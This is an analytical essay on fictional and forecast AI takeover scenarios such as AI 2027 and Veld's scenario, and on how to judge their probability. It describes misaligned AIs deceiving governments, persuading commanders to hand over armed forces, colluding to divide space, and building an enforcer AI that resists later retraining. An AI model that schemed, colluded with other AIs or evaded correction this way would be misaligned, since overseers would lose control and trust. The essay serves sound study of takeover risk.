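A lead can also disappear. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain gets ahead again because it has five times as much computing power and American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25%, later by 40%. So even in this story, OpenBrain's lead is too small for it to make its AI safe and still stay in front.

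Open models, whose weights anyone can download, might also keep the leader in check. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that they would arrive too late if the intelligence explosion took only a year or two. He also expects companies to face pressure to stop publishing models that people could use for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro took three months to match a closed American model, which is a short delay at today's pace but would be a very long one during an intelligence explosion.

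### From software to physical power

An AI that excels at research won't necessarily win wars. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to develop terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Each country then gives its AI more control over its armed forces and arms industry, so the AIs gain armies without having to fight for them. That makes the step to physical power easier to believe, but only if officials already trust their AIs.

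Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario makes the leading AI far more capable while everyone else's abilities stay much the same. He expects people to use new technology for defence too, and he would like local authorities to run physical security so that no single AI controls it. He says his arguments get stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

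Readers reasonably replied that the new defensive technology would itself come from AI. In the race ending the best AIs are all on the same side, so they could leave out anything that threatened them. Readers also pointed out that a country such as France would have to hold off robot forces from both the United States and China. Washington could divide its security among several independent AIs, they added, but that would slow it in the race, and officials have already decided that OpenBrain's AIs are safe.

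In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one reader challenged Buterin to write his own version, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over. The reader predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain how people could get tools to resist Consensus-1's persuasion when they depend on AI to build them. This seems to be the weakest point in Buterin's case, though it is much less of a problem if at least one strong AI is aligned with people.

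An AI might not need an army to take control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thinks human extinction is 10 to 20 years away but that people could permanently lose control within one to five years. He expects this to happen through economic competition or psychological influence. If he is right, AI could start making the important decisions long before it could win a war.

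### Beating the last rivals

*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that any AIs siding with people would have to stop every kind of attack that could lead to a takeover, while a misaligned AI needs only one to work. If there were five kinds of attack, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all five about 59% of the time.

But an attack that succeeds in one field doesn't necessarily win the whole conflict. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, by then called Deep-2, gain control of a lot of military technology but can't get into any country's nuclear command systems, so they still need countries to fight one another.

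How much the winner stands to gain also affects whether countries race. In the mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks, because less fear of losing control is needed for governments to prefer stopping. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes pausing rational in more cases. Governments that are sure there will be a single winner therefore have more reason to start a race, and that race could produce one.

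### Conquest, merger and partition

These stories can end with one winner in very different ways. According to the machine-written abstract of Clymer's story, U3 wins by conquest. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart avoid a fight by merging into Consensus-1, a new AI that inherits goals from both and ends up ruling the world.

The slowdown ending also has a Consensus-1, but there it enforces a bargain between two AIs. In July 2028, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts OpenBrain's aligned model, Safer-4, and admits that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China. The two agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In return for an extra few per cent, DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. They then design Consensus-1, using a peace treaty as cover. Safer-4 tells the White House everything,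 while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

| Ending | How one AI comes out on top | Whose goals it serves | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 story | Conquest | U3's | A few survive in confinement |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two AIs merge into Consensus-1 | Those of both AIs | They die after a period of plenty |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Consensus-1 enforces a division of space | Mostly those of the aligned American AI | They prosper, under whoever controls that AI |
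| Veld's scenario | Consensus-1 enforces a division of space | Those of three AIs, one of them aligned | They keep Earth and a quarter of space |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how a state with a decisive advantage could move world politics from anarchy to hierarchy. Anarchy here means only that no authority stands above the states. A merger or a partition can produce the same hierarchy even when nobody has a decisive advantage.

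### How Veld's AIs divide the universe

Veld's scenario is the one that is hard to reconcile with the four premises. The lead changes hands twice in about two months. China overtakes the United States by early November 2027, and the United States narrowly regains the lead in December. No AI gains enough physical power to win, and none defeats another.

On 4 December, Iran attacks an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could bring a nuclear response. American officials are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States retaliates against Iran but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 decide they probably won't get the world war they need and offer Elara-3 a bargain.

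Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's leaders.

Elara-3's share looks small, given that its side would probably win a war. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything. For example, if a quarter of space seemed 75% as good to it as the whole, it would take the quarter over a 70% chance of winning everything and a 30% chance of getting nothing. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a similar enforcer, and the aligned AI is also the stronger one, but it gets most of space.

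To enforce the deal, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs estimate that it will take nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run nothing else. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. They hope hidden computers add up to less than 5% of the total. The economy suffers, and some people want to leave the deal. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

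Only the most senior American officials know that the AIs have divided up space. Other governments believe they have signed an arms control treaty, and the authoritarian ones later fall. Humanity settles many galaxies under a world government led by the United States, but three-quarters of space is out of its reach forever.

### Three shares and one ruler

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to fend off threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as territory. Consensus-1 appears to do both. A challenger would need AI chips, but Consensus-1 runs on most of them and limits how fast anyone can improve an AI. It also controls territory by upholding the division of space.

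Dividing planets between Agent-4 and Deep-2 doesn't rule out a singleton. Bostrom says a singleton can contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and that a superintelligent one might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 can do what it wants with its own planets but can't take Deep-2's. A reader of the scenario compared this to property law, which lets owners use what they own and deters others from taking it.

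In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 can be called the decision-maker even though other AIs chose the treaty's terms. It decides whether a party has broken the treaty, and by 2029 nobody can overrule it on that. Its duty to the treaty explicitly takes precedence over later orders and attempts to retrain it.

Distance is a more serious problem. Bostrom says that a world government wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. If Deep-2 could grow strong enough on distant planets to defy Consensus-1, the world would be multipolar again. But in Veld's telling, Consensus-1 remains the arbiter after the AIs leave Earth. So by Bostrom's definition, the world in this ending becomes a singleton around the end of 2028. For most of that year, several governments and three AIs could still wreck the treaty.

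A singleton can have more than one winner. It is defined by who has the final say, and Veld's three AIs all get much of what they want.

Veld changed so much in the middle of the story that he was surprised to finish close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, he says he first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or his own lack of imagination, and he admits he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

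The resemblance is weak evidence about what would actually happen. Veld worked with the *AI 2027* team and shared many of its assumptions. He also thought the deal might well collapse into a world war, and he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo suggested that the United States might instead keep racing and win everything. That would probably also produce a singleton, but a very different one.

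### Why AIs that don't trust each other might build an enforcer

Apart from the authors' shared assumptions, the plots might keep arriving at an enforcer because two AIs can both prefer a deal to a war and still each expect the other to break the deal as soon as it benefits from doing so. The mutual dependence that holds Agent-4 and Deep-2 together can't work with Elara-3, which might soon become strong enough to crush them both. Veld compares building an enforcer to people accepting a government so that their neighbours can't rob them.

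Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how the changeover to Consensus-1 could protect both sides. Suppose two equally strong countries, each with 100 units of computing power, have each moved 30 units to the new AI when one of them cheats. The cheater has 70 units left, against the 30 it has already moved and the other country's 100, so it is outmatched by 130 to 70. Cheating becomes less attractive as more chips change over, and at the halfway point the cheater would be outmatched by 150 to 50.

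The figures are less reassuring when one side starts out much stronger. In the slowdown ending, the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China, or 50 units to China's 10. If only chips counted, the United States could cheat and still have the advantage until it had replaced 40% of its chips. At that point, its 30 unreplaced units would equal its 20 replaced units plus China's 10. China would have to accept the risk of cheating until then, although replacing the most important American chips first would shorten this period.

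The arrangement also requires the AIs to give Consensus-1 exactly the goals they agreed on. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but will be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent AI, since a method that makes an AI follow a company's rules should also make it follow a treaty. Gatlen doubts the AIs would solve it so soon, and intuitively gives Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of aligning its successor well enough in the month that *AI 2027* allows and a 21.3% chance of believing it has succeeded.

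Merging two AIs' values would be harder still, because each model's values are entangled with its entire network. Gatlen thinks there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. This is a bigger problem for the merger in the race ending than for a partition, where the enforcer has to follow an agreement but needn't share all its designers' goals. Even so, Veld's AIs are only fairly sure that Consensus-1 will keep their bargain.

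The AIs must also be able to check on each other. Gatlen compares the problem to the market for "lemons", used cars whose faults the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. A weaker AI can't easily tell whether a stronger one has built in a trick, so it may demand more compensation than the stronger one will give. Hidden datacentres are a smaller problem, at least at first. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a secret site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. Over time, the country better at hiding chips would gain an advantage.

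Finally, the hardware has to be replaceable. A country could quickly switch ordinary chips back to its old AI, so the agreement depends on new chips that run only Consensus-1 and on inspectors who can detect tampering. Veld's temporary measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand. Without that investment, the AIs might have wanted a deal but been unable to enforce it.

Gatlen proposes a lottery as an alternative to fighting. Suppose a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10% chance that DeepCent's AI wins. If they instead agreed to delete one at random, with the same four-to-one odds in Agent-5's favor, Agent-5's chance of survival would double to 80% and its rival's to 20%. But this deal would also need an enforcer, because the loser would have every reason to keep a hidden copy, and no third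 party is strong enough to stop it.

### Many AIs under one set of laws

Before they worked on *AI 2027*, Alexander talked to Kokotajlo and others about how a world of many strong AIs might last. In one scenario from these talks, AI improves steadily, so no model gets far ahead. People hand most of the economy to millions of AI assistants whose goals differ slightly from people's. The AIs also differ from one another, so they find it useful to keep something like today's markets, laws and democratic government. They earn money, possibly much more than people do, and pursue their goals legally.

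People in this world would be poor and weak but still have rights. Alexander compares them to Native Americans, who lost most of their land and power but now have the same legal protection as other citizens. Part of the reason is that other minorities would feel threatened if the government took that protection away. AIs might protect people's rights for the same reason, fearing that they could lose their own next.

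Kokotajlo gave this only about a 5% chance of working. AIs might exclude humans without worrying about their own rights, since humans are obviously different from them. There may also be very few factions. If every copy of a company's model has the same values, three to ten AI companies would produce three to ten factions. These could make treaties with one another, as Veld's AIs do, and would have little use for laws that protect individuals. People would have a better chance if copies of the same model developed different values.

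Growiec and Prettner's argument also gives a reason to doubt that this legal order would last. If a small advantage compounds, the strongest AI eventually no longer needs the law's protection and can ignore the law. The other AIs could try to prevent this with a speed limit like the one in Veld's scenario, but they would have to enforce it against the AI best able to evade it.

If the legal order did last, it might be a singleton. Bostrom counts a single self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it spreads everywhere and coordinates behaviour across all of world society. He thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form, which could happen without any AI conquering the world. He based this partly on the growth of human societies from small bands into city-states, nations and international organisations.

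### Losing control without a winner

People could also lose control even if no AI tries to take it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies and armed forces handing decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason such as saving money. As AI speeds everything up, only more AI can keep pace. Eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, much as nobody could shut off the power grid today.

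A balance between competing AIs wouldn't prevent this and could make it worse. Growiec and Prettner point out that a company that insists on slow human decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. They also expect a lasting balance of power between several highly capable AIs to be bad for people's influence and access to resources.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of gradual scenario for leaving out conflict. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues, expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little. Jedlička thinks their work includes feedback that makes this loss worse but omits feedback that could slow it, such as protest movements and changes in public attitudes. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major upheaval before such AI arrives.

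This is a fair criticism, and it also applies to the race ending of *AI 2027*, where hardly anyone resists after 2027. But conflict doesn't always help people keep control. In Veld's scenario, public anger helps get Agent-4 shut down in the United States. A few weeks later, fear of war makes leaders elsewhere more willing to put Agent-4 in charge of their weapons.

A world with many developers can go badly in more ordinary ways. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each, treats the number of leading developers as an open question. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", competitors hire researchers away from the leading company, and within four months another company matches its breakthrough and publishes the weights. By December 2027, outsiders have removed the safeguards. Criminals use the model for a wave of hacking, and nobody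 can take back the copies. No AI rules the world in 2029, but small businesses have to pay AI companies for protection, and people must constantly be on guard online.

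## What a takeover story can and cannot show

A takeover story is coherent if its steps fit together. It is plausible if each step could really happen, given what people know about AI, companies and governments, and likely if a large share of the futures we might get would look like it. The story in which Consensus-1 controls the world in 2029 and the one in which that world is in "Decentralised mayhem" are both coherent, though they can't both come true. A story can be coherent but implausible, or plausible but very unlikely, so it matters which of these an author is claiming.

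In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that only the leading AI gets much stronger in the story. He is partly objecting that the story is inconsistent, since people in the race ending can also expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. His readers reply that the same AIs would design the defences, which removes the contradiction but doesn't make the story more likely.

### What the authors claim

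Mukobi, who works on technical AI governance and safety, claims little more than that the story is plausible. In the preface, Mukobi offers one way that human-level AI might arrive within about a year and warns that most of the guesses are probably wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares also aim for plausibility. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another answer on their book's website, they call the Sable story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to include strange details that readers would find hard to believe. In 1925, most people had never driven a car, listened to the radio or seen a refrigerator, so an accurate description of social media would have sounded absurd to them. A story can therefore seem plausible partly because its author left out the odd parts.

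Kokotajlo and colleagues claim more for their scenario. In their foreword, they give predictive accuracy as the goal and call the scenario their best guess, although it depicts only one of many possible futures. Yet the team's median estimates for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

A best guess can also be very unlikely. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but its chance is only 0.6%, and a typical sequence has about four tails. Similarly, a writer who always chooses the likeliest next event describes a future with no surprises, which is the equivalent of ten heads.

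Kokotajlo has some evidence that writing scenarios can work as forecasting. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a quicker one that got many things wrong but predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step. It is only one scenario, and people probably wouldn't mention it so often if it had failed. It also covered the kind of trends that *AI 2027* extends through 2026, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a superintelligence.

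### Eight steps at 80%

Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. At 90% a step, the chance would be 43%, and at 70%, under 6%.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but often makes it more convincing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman called Linda in a way that made it easy to imagine her as a feminist. Many people judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* reports that statistical training made little difference. Some people may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Still, a reader makes the same mistake if an AI's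 escape with the help of Chinese hackers seems more likely than an escape of any kind.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this problem in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* to argue that the story has practically no chance of coming true. He imagined eight critical conditions, gave each an independent 5% chance, which he considered generous, and multiplied them to get a probability of about one in 26 billion.

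That number depends heavily on Marcus's simplifying assumption that the conditions are independent. If the first condition had a 5% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 1%. Some steps in *AI 2027* are linked in this way, since an AI that speeds up research makes the next AI easier to build.

Marcus also grouped steps that might happen late with steps that might never happen. He doubted that agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and pointed out that if they came late, everything after them would too. That is a good argument against the stories' dates, some of which have already proved wrong, but a delay would only postpone the takeover. The story can't happen at all if AI systems never develop dangerous goals.

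Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky uses an example from the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the estimates for the later stages should have been higher.

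The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training doesn't align them (30%).
- Better methods don't either (30%).
- Nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss (40%).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

The product is 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that people tend to give middling numbers to steps they know little about, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable. Multiplying can also make extinction look likely. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of extinction is 63%. Bentham's Bulldog knew that long lists can mislead and tried to allow for the earlier failures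 at each stage, so he and Harms mostly disagree about whether he allowed for them enough.

His five stages are also much broader than a plot. He doesn't mention China, a pandemic or a committee vote in them, so his 2.6% covers a great many stories.

### Adding up the routes

An unlikely story can still have a likely ending, because other stories can end the same way. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a particular path becomes very unlikely after an author makes only a few choices, but they reply that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path. Sable's story, for example, could have started with a breakthrough in long-term memory, a new algorithm after years of stagnation, or slow progress that eventually crossed a threshold.

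The logic is sound, but the probabilities of the routes still have to be combined. Suppose each route has eight steps and each step has an 80% chance of happening, which gives the whole route a 16.8% chance. Adding the chances of ten such routes gives an impossible 168%, because the sum counts a world more than once if several routes would work in it. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 100% minus the chance that they all fail. But takeover stories usually share some steps, such as AI that automates research and wrong goals that nobody corrects. The last column of the table assumes that the first four steps are the same in every story and the rest are independent.

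| Number of routes | Simple addition | Independent routes | Routes with the same first four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| 10 | 168% | 84% | 41% |

Adding more stories cannot raise the last column above 41%, the chance of getting through the four common steps. The reply therefore works well against doubts about a late step, such as whether U3 could start a war, since an AI might win without one. It does not address doubts about whether the AI will have the wrong goals in the first place.

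Yudkowsky and Soares think this doubt is mistaken. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and expect that story to depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They also say their case has to rest on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the details of Sable's story.

A proper total would need a list of most of the routes, a probability for each, and an estimate of how much they overlap. Small errors in the probabilities add up. If twenty routes each had a 1% chance but were each estimated at 3%, simple addition would give 60% instead of 20%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point, and adds that people rarely write the sum down. They just say there are many ways for something to happen, so critics have no numbers to check.

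Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the total chance of permanent loss into two parts so that nothing is counted twice. The first part is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the result is permanent. The second is the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe, for example because people gradually hand over control. With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance that it proves permanent give 3%. If the gradual route has a 4% chance, the total is 7%, and counting only catastrophes would leave out more than half of it.

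### Why the stories agree

Anyone who sets out to write a two-year takeover has already decided how several steps turn out. Research has to accelerate, the AI has to gain physical power soon afterward, and nobody can stop it, because otherwise the takeover would fail or take longer than two years. A hundred such stories would share these events whether fast takeovers were common or almost impossible, so the similarity is very little evidence about how fast a real takeover would be.

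Mukobi chose the date first and looked for a way to reach it. Yudkowsky and Soares set the start of their story as early as possible because a later setting would have required them to invent more technology. They say they are uncertain whether anything like the story will happen soon.

*AI 2027* is a partial exception, because its authors wrote the race branch without aiming for a particular ending. They wanted the other branch to end well, and found it harder to write because they had to start from a bad situation. Because they didn't choose that difficulty, it is slightly better evidence than the ending. But authors with different beliefs about alignment might not have found the branch difficult to write.

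The stories also come from a small group of people who read one another's work. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project cites Clymer's story as an example of an alternative scenario good enough for a $2,500 prize, so the *AI 2027* team knew it well. Thomas Larsen, a member of that team, used to do research at the institute where Soares is president. Veld's ending resembles that of *AI 2027* partly because he borrowed Consensus-1 from it.

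Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*. Those who agreed to be named include Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, where Clymer works, as well as Cotra and Mowshowitz, who have since written about the acceleration of AI research. Marcus is also named, so not all reviewers were supporters. Even the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues thanks Kokotajlo and Cotra for their feedback.

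Five of these stories therefore provide less evidence than five independent ones would, though this doesn't make them wrong. If they were measurements whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all five would be about as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent measurements. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure.

Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists, who might question assumptions that AI researchers share. They also think structured disagreement is more useful to officials than consensus, because it can show whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

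### Taking the plot out of the author's hands

In a tabletop exercise, the players can refuse to act as the plot requires. AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. Past players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

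Most exercises end with superintelligence, sometimes aligned and sometimes not. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises include a world war. This wide range of results is useful evidence that the race ending isn't the only believable continuation. However, the players start with the superhuman coder already built, so they can't test whether research would speed up enough to produce one. These descriptions also don't give frequencies, and even an exact count would depend partly on the rules and on what the players already believed about AI.

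Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a given policy would change the odds. A story with branching endings can help with this. The two branches of *AI 2027* are identical until the committee votes, so a reader can see what the authors think a different vote would change. But the authors still decide what follows each vote, and the slowdown ending turns out well only if several other things also go right.

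The Centre for Future Generations based its scenarios partly on morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties, give each several possible values and look for combinations that make sense. Five uncertainties with three values each give 243 combinations, including many that a novelist would be unlikely to choose. The centre also consulted groups of experts, but it doesn't claim that others could repeat its method exactly.

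For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and kept passages that explained in some detail how an outcome came about. Of these, 40 scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of losing control of AI. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost.

In eight of the 12 scenarios, people can still contain the damage, though the losses may be enormous. The other four, including *AI 2027*, end in extinction. Stix and colleagues priced extinction at about $540 trillion by averaging an older estimate with the total wealth of the world, and they acknowledge that a clear-cut ending like this passes their test more easily than a messy one. They left out scenarios in which people survive but lose control of their future. They also did not estimate likelihoods, so a scenario's inclusion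 shows that its outcome is specific but not that it is probable.

Extinction scenarios are less common, possibly because there are too many unknowns to tell such a story clearly. There may also not be many ways for extinction to happen, which would weaken the argument that many routes lead to it.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard. They break a sudden catastrophe into four steps: an AI process has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and people can't recover. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next. METR's measurement at Anthropic, for example, bears on the research stage of a takeover story but not on any later stage.

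Even a pandemic that destroyed every government wouldn't by itself explain why scattered survivors could never rebuild. U3's hidden bases provide a reason, but only if they can keep running after the collapse.

### Finding the step to dispute

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on vague theory illustrated by parables, and for devoting a third of their book to the story of Sable. This is a fair objection to using a story as proof. A critic could find ten unlikely details in the story without weakening Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it doesn't depend on those details being true.

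A detailed story makes it easier to find the claims that matter. A reviewer for Lawfare reduced the book's case to three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Someone who thinks an early failure would lead governments to act can focus on the last question without settling the other two.

Stories also reveal steps that an author forgot. Mukobi's readers asked why nobody had switched ALICE off, and Veld noticed that Agent-4 gave up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In a general argument, "the AI avoids shutdown" can go unexplained, but a storyteller has to decide who orders the shutdown and why it fails. AI Futures Project offers $100 for criticism that identifies an error and at least $250 for criticism that changes the team's mind on an important forecast.

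Planners can use the steps in a takeover story even if they doubt its ending. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a review of current plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Planners can find others in these stories, such as a report from a company's safety team that its best model is probably misaligned.
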